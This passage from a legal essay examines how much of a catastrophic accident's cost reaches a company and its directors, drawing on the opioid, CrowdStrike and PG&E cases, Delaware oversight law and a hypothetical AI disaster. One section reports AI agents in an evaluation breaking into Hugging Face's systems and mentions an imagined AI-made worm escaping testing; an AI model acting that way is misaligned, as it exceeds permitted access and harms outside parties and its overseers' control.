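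In July 2021 AmerisourceBergen, now called Cencora, joined other distributors in a nationwide settlement of most of those suits, agreeing to pay up to about $6.4 billion over 18 years. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Stockholder Derivative Action* (2025), which lawyers for the parties drafted, the company's part depended on its market share, not on any finding or admission of liability. Dividing the payments this way meant that nobody had to trace a death to a specific shipment.

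Governments had other advantages. They could sue over a single nationwide pattern of conduct, and the federal Controlled Substances Act already required distributors to report suspicious orders. There were only a few large distributors, and all of them could pay over many years.

AmerisourceBergen's shareholders then sued its directors and two officers in December 2021 to recover for the company a cost they put at more than $7 billion. BLB&G's *Lebanon County Employees’ Retirement Fund and Teamsters Local 443*, a summary by the shareholders' lawyers, describes an allegation that the company had changed its criteria so that it flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of orders as suspicious. The directors replied that they had acted in good faith and that the company had met its legal obligations.

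The shareholders' suit nearly failed because a federal judge in West Virginia found that AmerisourceBergen had complied with its duties. The judge made that finding after a trial of two local communities' claims against the distributors. Laster rejected an argument that the shareholders had sued too late, but he dismissed their complaint in December 2022 because the finding made it hard to infer that the directors had knowingly let the company break the law. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him a year later, holding that he should not have treated another court's findings as established fact.

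A board committee then spent more than a year investigating the claims. In June 2025 a mediator proposed a settlement of $111.25 million, which both sides accepted. Bloomberg Law's *Cencora Directors Reach $111 Million Deal on Opioid Claims* (2025) reported the agreement in August, and the court approved it after a hearing in November. The defendants' insurers paid the settlement, which was about 1.7 percent of the $6.4 billion, a smaller fraction than Facebook recovered from its directors' insurers. Much of the public harm had become the company's loss, but very little of that loss fell on the people who were supposed to prevent it.

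### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, did enormous economic damage but cost CrowdStrike itself very little. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company sent its customers a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency telephone lines, much as the invented AI accident does.

Parametrix, a firm that models such losses for insurers, estimated that the outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) reports that airlines were hit hardest, losing an average of $143 million each. The estimate did not cover Microsoft, smaller businesses, foreign companies or the public.

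CrowdStrike itself lost far less. The *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its annual filing reports outage expenses of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year. CrowdStrike (2026) reports another $3.6 million for the next half-year. These expenses total about $181 million, or 3.4 percent of Parametrix's partial estimate of the harm. The total is net of insurance and excludes the cost of concessions CrowdStrike offered to keep customers, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

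A large part of the gap comes from claims that failed or have not yet succeeded. Airline passengers brought class actions over delayed and canceled flights, the kind of small losses class actions are meant for. The Airline Deregulation Act, a federal statute meant to keep states from regulating airlines, overrides state-law claims related to airline services. In June 2025 a judge in Texas dismissed the passengers' case against the software company on that ground, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed in May 2026. Neither court had to consider whether the company had been careless. Curley (2026) reports in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* that a passenger has asked the US Supreme Court to take the case.

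Delta Air Lines, which canceled 7,000 flights and put its losses at about $500 million, has got further. CrowdStrike's lawyer answered that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Contracts between software companies and their customers often cap damages, and AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* mentions such a cap in Delta's contract. In many states a cap does not protect a grossly negligent company, which helps explain why Delta accused CrowdStrike of gross negligence, alleging that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error.

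In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with its suit against CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta also claims that CrowdStrike trespassed on its computers, which treats the harm as interference with property rather than lost revenue. If Delta recovers the full $500 million, CrowdStrike's costs from the outage will almost quadruple.

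Some other victims have received money, though not necessarily at CrowdStrike's expense. CrowdStrike says its settlement offers to certain customers were immaterial and that its insurance covers all of them. A cyber insurer argues that third parties have already fully compensated United Airlines for its outage losses, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

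CrowdStrike may also have lost some customers, but its revenue in the three months to July 2026 was $1.47 billion, 26 percent more than a year earlier. Only customers can threaten to take their business elsewhere. An airline's passengers never chose CrowdStrike, so they had no business to withdraw from it.

Investors at first expected much higher costs than CrowdStrike has since reported. Its shares fell 32 percent in 11 days, wiping out $25 billion of market value, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). That is nearly 140 times the reported costs. Investors sued CrowdStrike for fraud, accusing it of hiding inadequate testing. A judge dismissed their case in January 2026 because they had not shown an intent to deceive.

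Other shareholders filed eight derivative suits against the directors and officers, most of which waited for the fraud case to finish. The plaintiffs in the Texas group dropped their case in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Shareholders Drop Board Suit Over Massive IT Outage* (2026) reports. Two suits in the Delaware Court of Chancery were still on hold when CrowdStrike filed its annual report that March. Even if shareholders prove bad faith, the loss to recover will be fairly small unless Delta wins.

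### What AI developers have paid so far

The largest sums that AI developers have paid to outsiders involve copying rather than accidents. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Copyright law allows damages of at least $750 for each registered work infringed, without proof of financial loss, so a company that copies many works could owe a large sum even if each owner lost little.

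The recent derivative suits over AI concern the same kind of harm. Konnath (2026), in *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*, describes a claim filed in August that Apple's directors and executives knowingly used copyrighted material to develop its AI services. In November a shareholder of Alphabet, Google's parent, filed a complaint accusing the board of ignoring red flags about the use of creative works, images and voiceprints to train AI, and alleging that a "tidal wave of litigation" has followed (Eslinger, 2026, Law360).

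In May journalists and podcasters sued Google, Nvidia and Microsoft in Illinois for using their voices to train AI products, as Bloomberg Law's *Reporters Sue Nvidia, Google, Microsoft Over AI Voice Models* (2026) reports. Copyright and biometric claims help derivative plaintiffs because such claims allege that the company broke the law, which the SolarWinds shareholders could not show, and put a dollar amount on each work or person. The Apple and Alphabet suits are not a sign that directors will soon pay for AI accidents.

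Deaths have so far produced less certain costs. Families have sued OpenAI, among them the parents of a Texas A&M University student who say that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself. Unless OpenAI settles or loses, such suits cost it mainly legal fees. A verdict against a company adds to its losses and also makes it hard for its board to claim later that it had no warning. Petrin discusses a jury's finding that Meta and YouTube deliberately built addictive platforms that harmed a young user. John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, responded to the verdict by asking what the companies' boards would do about it.

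The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was closer to the kind of accident that worries AI safety researchers. OpenAI acknowledged the next month, in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that AI agents it was running in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI does not appear to have paid a fine or compensation by early October. However, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The lost training time is a loss to OpenAI, although an expert would struggle to put a price on it, and the pause did not compensate Hugging Face.

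Hugging Face might still have a claim. The federal computer-crime statute lets the victim of a break-in sue only if the intruder acted intentionally. If no person told the agents to break in, the claim may fall into the gap that Petrin describes for wrongs requiring intent. A negligence claim looks more promising. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a computer worm that an AI model creates during testing and that escapes onto millions of machines. They thought the developer could be liable for failing to contain it. Hugging Face would also find causation easier to prove than most victims of AI would, because OpenAI has publicly attributed the intrusion to its own agents.

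### Fines and limits on liability

A government can fine a company without tracing any individual's injury, but only if the company has broken a rule, and usually only up to a maximum. The table gives the main limits in three AI laws and the damages available under the Illinois biometric law.

| Law | Maximum | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for banned uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher | National authorities |
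| EU AI Act, for developers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | $1,000 per person for negligence and $5,000 for recklessness or intent, or actual damages if higher | The people affected |

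The California and New York fines are trivial for a company with $80 billion in net assets, but the European fines are not. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion for breaching its duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, though that would be only 0.3 percent of the harm if its system had caused $500 billion of damage. The Illinois amounts are small for each person but add up when many people are affected. A company that recklessly took voiceprints from a million people could owe $5 billion, even if none of them lost any money.

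Legislatures can also reduce what victims recover. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the American nuclear industry's liability for a radiation accident. Kierans and colleagues explain that the cap is tied to the insurance available to the industry, and that victims can expect quick payment up to that amount. They think a similar arrangement could encourage AI developers to accept federal certification of their safety practices, but they acknowledge that a cap on liability doesn't change the danger.

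Legislatures could also protect any developer that has complied with the regulations. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that they may do this but advise caution, because regulators can fall behind the technology or come under the influence of the companies they oversee.

### What the invented accident costs the developer

Suppose the developer in the invented accident eventually pays $60 billion in judgments and settlements. The $500 billion of harm to outsiders might divide as follows.

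| Who was hurt | Harm | Developer pays | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that lost trade and had no contract with the developer | $280 billion | Nothing | Economic loss rule |
| The developer's business customers | $100 billion | $15 billion | Caps on damages in their contracts |
| Households with small losses | $40 billion | $5 billion | Cost of bringing claims |
| Injured people and owners of damaged property | $80 billion | $40 billion | Proof of causation |
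| Total | $500 billion | $60 billion | |

If some states let the shopkeepers sue for lost business, the first line alone could bankrupt the developer. If the contracts excluded nearly all liability to customers, the developer would pay much less than $60 billion.

The developer also bears $5 billion in fines, legal fees, repairs, lost business and other costs. This brings its loss to $65 billion, or 13 percent of the harm to outsiders, which it can pay from its $80 billion in net assets. The 13 percent may be too high, since CrowdStrike's reported costs were a much smaller share of the damage.

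Directors who had to repay the company's entire loss would owe $65 billion. If Congress had capped victims' claims at $10 billion, the same accident would cost the developer $15 billion. The most that shareholders could recover would then fall by $50 billion, even though the directors' conduct was the same.

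## When the harm is larger than the company can pay

The hypothetical developer lost $65 billion and could pay it from $80 billion in net assets, mainly because most of its victims had no good claim. It might be held liable for $250 billion if more states let shopkeepers sue for lost trade and judges refused to enforce the liability limits in its contracts. A court can order a company to pay more than it owns, so the developer would owe the full $250 billion, but its victims could collect only what it has.

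### What the victims can collect

Shareholders don't have to make up the difference. Under limited liability, they can lose the money they put into their shares, but they don't owe the company's debts. Directors don't owe those debts merely because they sit on the board, either. If the developer had no other debts and no insurance, and sold everything it owned for $80 billion, its victims would receive 32 cents for each dollar it owed them, and its shares would be worthless. The victims would probably get less, since bankruptcy lawyers cost money and few buyers would pay full price for an AI business that had just shut down hospitals.

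Limited liability lets people invest in a business without risking their homes or closely monitoring its managers. The company's creditors bear the risk that investors avoid. A bank can charge more interest or demand collateral for taking that risk, but a hospital patient harmed by AI from a developer they had never heard of can do neither.

Limited liability also reduces what a company gains by being careful. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. Suppose a $1 billion safety measure would cut the chance of a $250 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. A company able to pay the full damages would buy the measure, because it would lower expected damages by $2.5 billion. The invented developer can lose no more than $80 billion, so the measure would save it only $800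 million on average, and the developer would make more money without it. Shavell showed that such a company also has too little reason to limit a dangerous activity or to buy insurance, which would cover losses it could otherwise leave to its victims.

This reasoning assumes a company cares only about its own money, but managers who would lose their jobs and reputations may be more careful than it predicts. Still, van der Merwe and colleagues also conclude that accident law gives an AI developer no financial reason to take proper care against harms that would cost more than the company is worth. They discuss requiring developers to carry insurance for more than they could pay themselves, so that the premiums would reflect some of the danger. But insurers usually cap their payouts, and they may refuse to cover a catastrophe whose likelihood and size nobody can estimate. Safety regulation is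 the more obvious remedy, since a regulator can require precautions before an accident whether or not the company could pay for the harm.

### Who sues when the shares are worthless

An insolvent company still owns its claim against its directors, but its shareholders have little reason to pursue it. After the developer pays out its $80 billion, it still owes its victims $170 billion. The victims would take the first $170 billion recovered from the directors, and the shareholders would get only what was left.

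The developer has probably lost $250 billion, though this is debatable. The accident took it from $80 billion in net assets to $170 billion below zero, and it still owes what it can't pay. Its directors could argue that it lost only $80 billion, because a company can't lose more than it has. An award of $80 billion would still leave the developer insolvent. Directors' personal wealth and insurance are far smaller than either sum.

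In *North American Catholic v. Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court decided who may bring the claim once a company is insolvent. Clearwire, a wireless company, had agreed to acquire radio licenses from a Catholic educational foundation and its partners for more than $24.3 million. The market for such licenses collapsed in 2002, and Clearwire ran out of money. The foundation sued three Clearwire directors who also worked for Goldman Sachs, Clearwire's main source of funds. It said they had put the bank's interests first when they owed duties to Clearwire's creditors.

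The foundation lost because it sued only in its own name. The court held that creditors cannot sue directors directly for breaching their duties as directors, even after the company becomes insolvent. But creditors of an insolvent company can bring a derivative suit. They have replaced the shareholders as the people who benefit when the company's value rises, so they have the same reason to pursue its claims.

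The court refused direct suits mainly because creditors already have other protection, including contracts, liens, fraud law and bankruptcy law, and because directors need to be free to bargain hard with individual creditors for the good of the company. The point about contracts and liens applies much better to lenders than to accident victims, who never had a chance to negotiate. The court left creditors free to bring direct claims against directors on other grounds, such as an ordinary tort, but a patient would then have to show that a director had personally wronged him.

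Creditors who sue on the company's behalf face the same defenses the company would. In a 2004 case published by FindLaw, a creditor argued that a charter protecting careless directors from damages did not bind creditors, because the statute allowing such charters never mentions them. The Court of Chancery disagreed, reasoning that mismanagement injures the company directly and its creditors only indirectly, even when the company is insolvent. Injured outsiders who bring an oversight claim must therefore prove bad faith, as shareholders must.

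Creditors must also show that the company is insolvent. In *Quadrant v. Vertin* (2015), Laster considered when it must be. The case involved Athilon, a company that sold protection against defaults and became insolvent in the 2008 financial crisis. A creditor accused Athilon of making payments on debt held by its controlling owner when it could have deferred them. The owner then carried out transactions meant to make Athilon solvent again, and Athilon asked the court to dismiss the creditor's claims. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Delaware Court of Chancery Decision Rejecting Continuous Insolvency Requirement* (2015) explains that Laster refused because the company need only be insolvent when the creditor sues. Shareholders keep their right to sue, so both groups could bring claims over the same conduct.

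Under the test Laster preferred, a company is insolvent if its debts exceed the reasonable market value of its assets. *Quadrant Structured Prods. Co., Ltd. v. Vertin* also lets a creditor rely on a cash-flow test, under which a company is insolvent if it can't pay its debts as they come due. Either test would be hard to apply soon after an AI disaster, when most claims against the developer would still be unproven. If a judge valued those claims at $70 billion, the developer would be solvent and only its shareholders could sue, but at $90 billion its victims could sue too. Laster acknowledged that courts often settle such questions only with hindsight.

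Directors of an insolvent company may keep it running, rather than close it and pay out what is left, if they honestly believe it can become profitable. They owe creditors no special duty to choose a safer business plan. A developer's board could therefore respond to a ruinous accident by releasing another risky product in the hope of making the company solvent again. If the gamble failed, people the company had already injured would bear the loss. They would have a claim against the directors only if the directors had acted in bad faith or for their own benefit.

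### An oversight claim after bankruptcy

Once a company files for bankruptcy, its claim against the directors usually passes to a trustee or administrator who acts for the creditors as a group. Federal bankruptcy law counts people with disputed or unproven claims as creditors, so injured outsiders have a stake in what the trustee recovers.

A trustee may also find it easier than a shareholder to bring an oversight claim. According to Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al*, the Food and Drug Administration sent the drug company Teligent numerous warning letters about its factories between 2016 and 2021. Teligent later went bankrupt, and the administrator of its bankruptcy plan had the company's successor sue the former directors and officers. In September 2025 Chancellor McCormick let the case proceed against the directors and two officers, but not against the chief financial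 officer. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Chapter 11 Administrator's Caremark Claims* quotes her as saying the alleged facts were "about as close to an utter failure" to set up a reporting system "as it gets".

Because the company itself was suing, the demand requirement did not apply. The administrator could also read all of the company's records, including emails between managers, before writing the complaint. McCormick wrote in the ruling, which is on the Delaware Court of Chancery's website, that with these advantages it "should be no surprise" that the complaint stated a claim. The pension funds that sued over Boeing's door-plug blowout had neither advantage, and they lost in August 2026 partly because they could not connect some of the warnings to what the directors knew. So an oversight claim may have its best chance of reaching trial after the company has failed, when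 any recovery goes mainly to creditors. But McCormick decided only whether the claim could go ahead, and the administrator still had to prove it.

A trustee cannot bring every claim that arises from the company's collapse. In a separate bankruptcy case, Counsel Stack's *Giuliano v. Fleming*, the court explained that a trustee may pursue the bankrupt company's own claims for its creditors' benefit, but not fraud claims that belong to creditors or shareholders. If there was fraud, the company had committed it and was not the victim, so its trustee had no fraud claim. By the same logic, the hypothetical developer's trustee could sue the directors over the debts the accident created, but not for a patient's pain.

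### PG&E and the fire victims' trust

Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), a California utility, became liable for wildfires linked to its equipment, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which burned the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, and the fire victims ended up owning its claim against its former directors and officers. The case is therefore a good test of how much such a claim is worth to outsiders.

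PG&E became liable for far more of the harm than most companies would. PG&E's *Other Contingencies and Commitments* (2022), a note in one of its quarterly filings, describes a doctrine called inverse condemnation. California courts have used it to hold utilities liable for property damage and interrupted business when their equipment was a substantial cause of a fire, even if nobody showed that the utility was careless. The courts reason that the whole community benefits from power lines, and that a utility can spread the cost by raising its rates. No similar doctrine makes AI developers pay for interrupted business, so a developer whose software did as much damage could owe much less.

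Under its plan to leave bankruptcy, PG&E agreed to pay more than $25 billion for wildfire losses, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Local and state governments and insurance companies received cash. A $13.5 billion settlement with individual victims went into a trust, funded half in cash and half in PG&E stock, according to a letter from the Fire Victim Trust (2022). The trust did not sell the last of its shares until December 2023, so victims' compensation depended partly on PG&E's share price for more than three years.

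Shareholders began filing derivative suits against PG&E's directors in November 2017. The bankruptcy halted those suits. The reorganization plan then transferred the company's claims over the fires to the victims' trust, and its trustee replaced the shareholders as plaintiff. According to the Associated Press (2022), the trustee alleged that former directors and officers had neglected their duty to make sure the utility's equipment wouldn't kill people. The court let a revised complaint go forward over the defendants' objections, and the parties settled for $117 million just before trial.

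The directors paid none of the $117 million settlement themselves. The reorganization plan had limited the trust to one part of PG&E's insurance, known as Side B, which reimburses a company for what it spends protecting its directors and officers from claims. The D&O Diary's *Wildfire Victims Reach $117 Million Settlement with PG&E Executives* (2022) described the transfer of the claims to the victims as highly unusual and perhaps unprecedented. It added that the settlement would have been roughly the fourteenth-largest derivative settlement at the time.

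The fire victims had to share this insurance with investors, who were also suing and alleged that PG&E had misled them about matters such as clearing vegetation near its power lines. PG&E expected $272 million from its directors' and officers' insurers. It planned to pay the trust first and use the remaining $155 million for the investors' claims.

After expenses and lawyers' fees, the trust kept $99.0 million, according to a court notice (Fire Victim Trust, 2023). It had announced plans to give the money first to federal agencies, which had their own claims for fighting the fires and helping victims (Fire Victim Trust, 2022). A court order required it to use certain settlements this way. Paying the agencies helped households indirectly by leaving them more of the trust's later recoveries.

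By 30 September 2026, the Fire Victim Trust had awarded victims $19.57 billion and paid them $13.72 billion. A final distribution, due on 14 October, will bring payments to 71.25 percent of the awards and leave about $5.6 billion unpaid. The $99.0 million from the suit against the directors and officers equals about 0.5 percent of the awards. Cathy Yanni, the trustee, had earlier sympathized with people who expected full payment, but said that "in bankruptcy, no one gets 100%", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

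The corporate-loss requirement did little to limit this recovery, because the fires had already cost PG&E billions of dollars and the victims owned its claim against its directors. The amount they could collect depended on an insurance policy. They owned the claim only because PG&E's bankruptcy plan gave it to them. If the company had stayed solvent, any money from its directors would have gone to PG&E.

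### Paying for a catastrophe before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay in advance for disasters that they could never afford. If a smaller accident revealed that a developer was running a much larger, uninsurable risk, a court would award punitive damages on top of compensation to reflect the larger risk.

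For example, suppose releasing the invented system creates a 1 percent chance of the $500 billion disaster and a 10 percent chance of a smaller failure that does $100 million of harm. The developer could pay at most $80 billion after the disaster, leaving $420 billion uncollected. A 1 percent chance of that shortfall has an expected cost of $4.2 billion. Because the smaller failure has only a 10 percent chance of happening, a court would have to award $42 billion in punitive damages after it to make the developer face that expected cost when deciding whether to release the system. The developer could pay that amount because it is below the $80 billion limit.

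The company pays punitive damages, so they would add to its loss in an oversight suit. The loss from the smaller failure would rise from $100 million to $42.1 billion. Shareholders could seek that sum from directors who ignored the danger in bad faith, even though the disaster never happened. The award would not prove bad faith by itself, particularly since Weil would relax the usual requirement that the defendant acted with malice or recklessness.

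The proposal faces a serious constitutional objection. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are 420 times as large. Four years later, in *Philip Morris v. Williams*, it held that a court may not use them to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of the harm Weil wants to charge for would fall on such people, though the Court has sometimes let punitive damages reflect harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused but did not. The proposal is also hard to apply because nobody knows how to measure the 1 percent chance. If the true chance were 0.1 percent, the right award would be $4.2 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between that award and the one in the example.

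A smaller accident also has to come first, and that may not happen. The first serious failure could kill everyone or leave no working courts. No victim would then bring a claim, no trustee would collect anything, and the company would never pay a fine or a settlement. A board that considered only the company's money would treat human extinction as no worse than an accident just large enough to bankrupt the company, because the company can lose no more than $80 billion in either case. Directors have a personal reason to prevent extinction, but the threat of an oversight suit does not strengthen it.

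## Proving that the board's failure caused the loss

Suppose the invented AI developer has lost its $65 billion and survived, and its shareholders can prove that the directors knowingly neglected their duty. To recover the money for the company, the shareholders must also show that the neglect caused the loss, meaning that the developer would still have the money if the board had done its job. Victims who won their own cases have shown that the developer's carelessness caused their injuries, but not that the board's neglect did, because an engineer can make a mistake that no board would have caught.

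Delaware judges have commented on proving that the board's failure caused the loss without having to decide the issue, and their argument goes back to a New York case from the 1920s.

### An inattentive director

In *Barnes v. Andrews*, Hand (1924) decided what a careless director owed after his company collapsed. The company planned to make engine starters but failed after long delays in getting its factory going. The receiver who took over the business sued a director named Andrews. The board had met only twice while Andrews served on it. He attended one meeting and had a good excuse for missing the other. Otherwise he relied on conversations with the company's president at home or while commuting, and he didn't press for details. Hand found that Andrews had neglected his duty. If he had asked more questions, he would have learned that the delays were putting the company in serious danger.

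Andrews still did not have to pay for the collapse. Hand treated his neglect as a tort, so the receiver had to show that a diligent director would have avoided a loss, and how large a loss. The receiver hadn't tried to show either. Hand asked the receiver's lawyer for a case where a court had made an inattentive director pay for the general failure of a business, and the lawyer apparently had none. In the cases Hand knew of, directors had let through something specific, such as an illegal loan. A court can fairly infer that a protest would have stopped an illegal loan. But nobody could say how much a single attentive director would have helped a company with a late factory and quarreling managers. Hand thought any explanation of what had gone wrong was "little better than a guess".

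He also explained why he would not make Andrews prove that the company would have failed anyway. If directors had to prove that, any who neglected their duties would owe the difference between what the company had and what it might have had if it had prospered. No one could calculate that sum, and sensible people would refuse to become directors.

An AI accident could resemble either situation. If the directors ignored a plan to release an illegal system, the release is like the illegal loan, and their protest would probably have stopped it. If the accident grew out of years of hurried work and thin testing, it is more like the failure of the starter company.

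### A reversal, and a cautious footnote

William Allen, the judge who later wrote the Caremark opinion, followed *Barnes* in 1991 in *Cede v. Technicolor*. Technicolor, a film-processing company, agreed in 1982 to sell itself to a company controlled by the investor Ronald Perelman. Most of the directors knew little or nothing about the sale until the meeting where they approved it, and Allen had "grave doubts" that they had taken enough care. But he ruled for the directors because the shareholder who sued had not shown that their carelessness caused it any loss.

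The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in 1993. Judges normally defer to a board's decisions under what lawyers call the business judgment rule. Directors who fail to inform themselves lose that protection, and must then prove that the sale was fair to the shareholders. If the shareholder had to prove an injury first, careless directors would escape having to prove anything. The court allowed that *Barnes* might still be good law, but it was a tort case, and tort principles had no place in deciding how closely a judge should review a board's decision. (When the case went back to him, Allen found that the sale had been fair, and the Supreme Court agreed.)

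This background helps explain Allen's caution three years later in the Caremark case. He wrote that shareholders would have to show that the directors knew or should have known about violations of law, that they made no good-faith effort to prevent or remedy them, and that this failure proximately caused the company's losses. He then added that, because of the Technicolor litigation, causation "may be thought to constitute an affirmative defense", which would leave the directors to prove that their failure did not cause the loss. In a footnote he declined to say who bore the burden, but said a judge would have to decide causation in any suit for losses, since nobody could assume that an adequate information system would "prevent all losses".

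The Technicolor ruling does not transfer easily to an oversight suit. It concerned a decision to sell at a particular price, and directors can offer evidence that a price was fair. Miller explains in *Wrongful Omissions by Corporate Directors* that Delaware judges review the process by which a board reached its decision, and a board that never considered a matter has no process to review. There is also no deal that directors could show was fair. The nearest equivalent would be proof that the loss would have happened anyway, which Hand refused to require from Andrews. The Delaware Supreme Court did not say whether directors must prove this. It was deciding how strictly to review a decision, and it stressed that shifting the burden to directors does not by itself make them liable.

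Caremark's history shows how much could depend on causation. The company became independent in November 1992, and nearly all of its directors joined the board that month. But the practices that led to its losses had begun under its former parent. According to one indictment, payments to a Minneapolis doctor ran from 1986 to 1993 and came to more than $1.1 million. New directors could not have stopped payments made years before they joined, although the company later had to pay for the whole scheme. A judge would have had to work out how much of the roughly $250 million loss the board could still have prevented.

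A better reporting system might not have prevented much of the loss. The directors already knew that the company had contracts with doctors who prescribed its treatments, and experts had told them that these contracts were lawful, though open to challenge. In February 1993 the company's outside auditor reported no material weaknesses in its controls. More reports like that would only have reassured the board. The directors would have needed to hear what prosecutors later alleged, that the Minneapolis doctor had done almost none of the consulting the company was paying him for.

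### Giving shareholders the benefit of the doubt

Roy Shapira, a law professor, predicts in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that judges will treat shareholders more generously than Hand treated the receiver. No oversight claim had gone to trial when he wrote in early 2025. The Facebook case has since reached trial and settled, but no Delaware judge appears to have ruled on causation after an oversight trial.

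Miller lists two older judgments against inattentive directors, if cases of looting count. In 2006 Delaware's Court of Chancery held directors liable for failing to stop a controlling shareholder from transferring nearly all of a company's assets to his family for nothing. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), New Jersey's Supreme Court held a director liable for failing to stop her sons, who were company officers, from taking money the company held in trust. The court reasoned that a threat to sue would have deterred them. In both cases somebody was taking specific assets, so the causal link was about as plain as in Hand's example of the illegal loan.

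Shapira starts from the fact that the duty of oversight is now part of the duty of loyalty. He argues that shareholders in a loyalty case, unlike accident victims, need to prove only a duty and a breach before the burden moves to the directors. Shareholders must prove causation if they ask for damages, but not if they ask for what the directors gained by their disloyalty.

Shapira acknowledges that neither judges nor scholars have said much about which test of causation applies. Under a but-for test, the shareholders win only if the loss would not have happened without the directors' failure. Under a substantial-factor test, which is easier to satisfy and is used for intentional torts, they may win if the failure contributed substantially to the loss. Because bad faith is a state of mind, courts could arguably treat an oversight failure like an intentional wrong. Under either test, he expects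 judges to resolve doubts about causation and damages against disloyal directors, because letting them benefit from the uncertainty would be unfair and would weaken deterrence.

His account is a little unclear about the burden of proof. He says that it moves to the directors once shareholders prove a breach, but also that shareholders who seek damages must show causation. Perhaps shareholders would need only a plausible case, which the directors would then have to rebut. Much could depend on whether judges see an oversight failure as a kind of tort, as Hand saw Andrews's neglect. Rhee (2013), in *The Tort Foundation of Duty of Care and Business Judgment*, denies that a breach of a director's duty is a tort but argues that tort principles explain when directors are liable for a breach. One of these principles is the economic loss rule, which keeps the shopkeepers in the invented accident from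 suing the developer. Rhee says similar reasoning explains why directors don't have to repay money that their company loses through their mere carelessness. But he is writing about the duty of care, so his argument helps directors less when shareholders have proved disloyalty.

Shapira also objects when judges consider the company's loss too early. In *Rojas v. Ellison* (2019), the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of the retailer J.C. Penney, noting that shareholders had to show that the directors' inaction "resulted in damage to the corporation". Shapira points out that at that stage the judge is deciding only whether the directors are so likely to be liable that they can't be trusted to decide whether the company should sue. How much they would eventually pay matters less. He is right that shareholders can't be expected to prove an amount before they have seen most of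 the evidence. But unless they seek only the directors' own gains, their complaint has to describe some loss, because otherwise they have nothing to recover for the company.

Causation can affect a case long before trial. When a company appoints a committee to investigate its shareholders' claims, as the opioid distributor Cencora did, the committee considers whether the claim is worth more than a trial would cost. A claim for billions is worth much less if the directors can probably show that the loss would have happened anyway.

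### Warnings that did not match the accident

McCormick (2022), in *City of Detroit Police & Fire Ret. Sys. v. Hamrock*, dismissed an oversight suit over gas explosions in Lawrence, Massachusetts, because the warnings that reached the board had too little to do with the accident. In September 2018, a crew working for a subsidiary of the energy company NiSource was replacing an old cast-iron gas main. Sensing lines on the old main reported its pressure to a regulator. The crew disconnected the main without moving the lines to the new one, so the regulator registered a drop in pressure and let high-pressure gas into low-pressure pipes. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person, injured 22 and damaged 131 structures.

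The subsidiary kept poor records of where its sensing lines ran. Technicians consulted old books they called their bibles, which were sometimes wrong. Shareholders argued that NiSource's directors had plenty of warning about bad records. Managers had told them that records were a weakness, and a 2016 slide listed poor records as 18 percent of the root causes of damage at the Massachusetts subsidiary. The directors also knew about a 2015 explosion in Ohio, after which a technician found an abandoned gas line missing from the company's records. In Indiana, another subsidiary had admitted 261 violations for failing to locate buried equipment in time and to keep accurate maps.

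McCormick decided that all this would not have put a reasonable observer on notice of the explosions in Lawrence. She found the general warnings about records too vague and considered the Ohio line an anomaly. The Indiana violations were a closer call, since a company that can't find its pipes for one purpose may not find them for another. But she thought the connection "too attenuated" because the violations involved different employees, in a different state, on unrelated projects.

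NiSource had issued a far better warning in September 2015, after a crew at another subsidiary nearly hit a sensing line. It told employees and contractors that breaking or disrupting such a line could over-pressurize the pipes and lead to a catastrophe. This notice did not help the shareholders because they could not show that it reached the board before the explosions.

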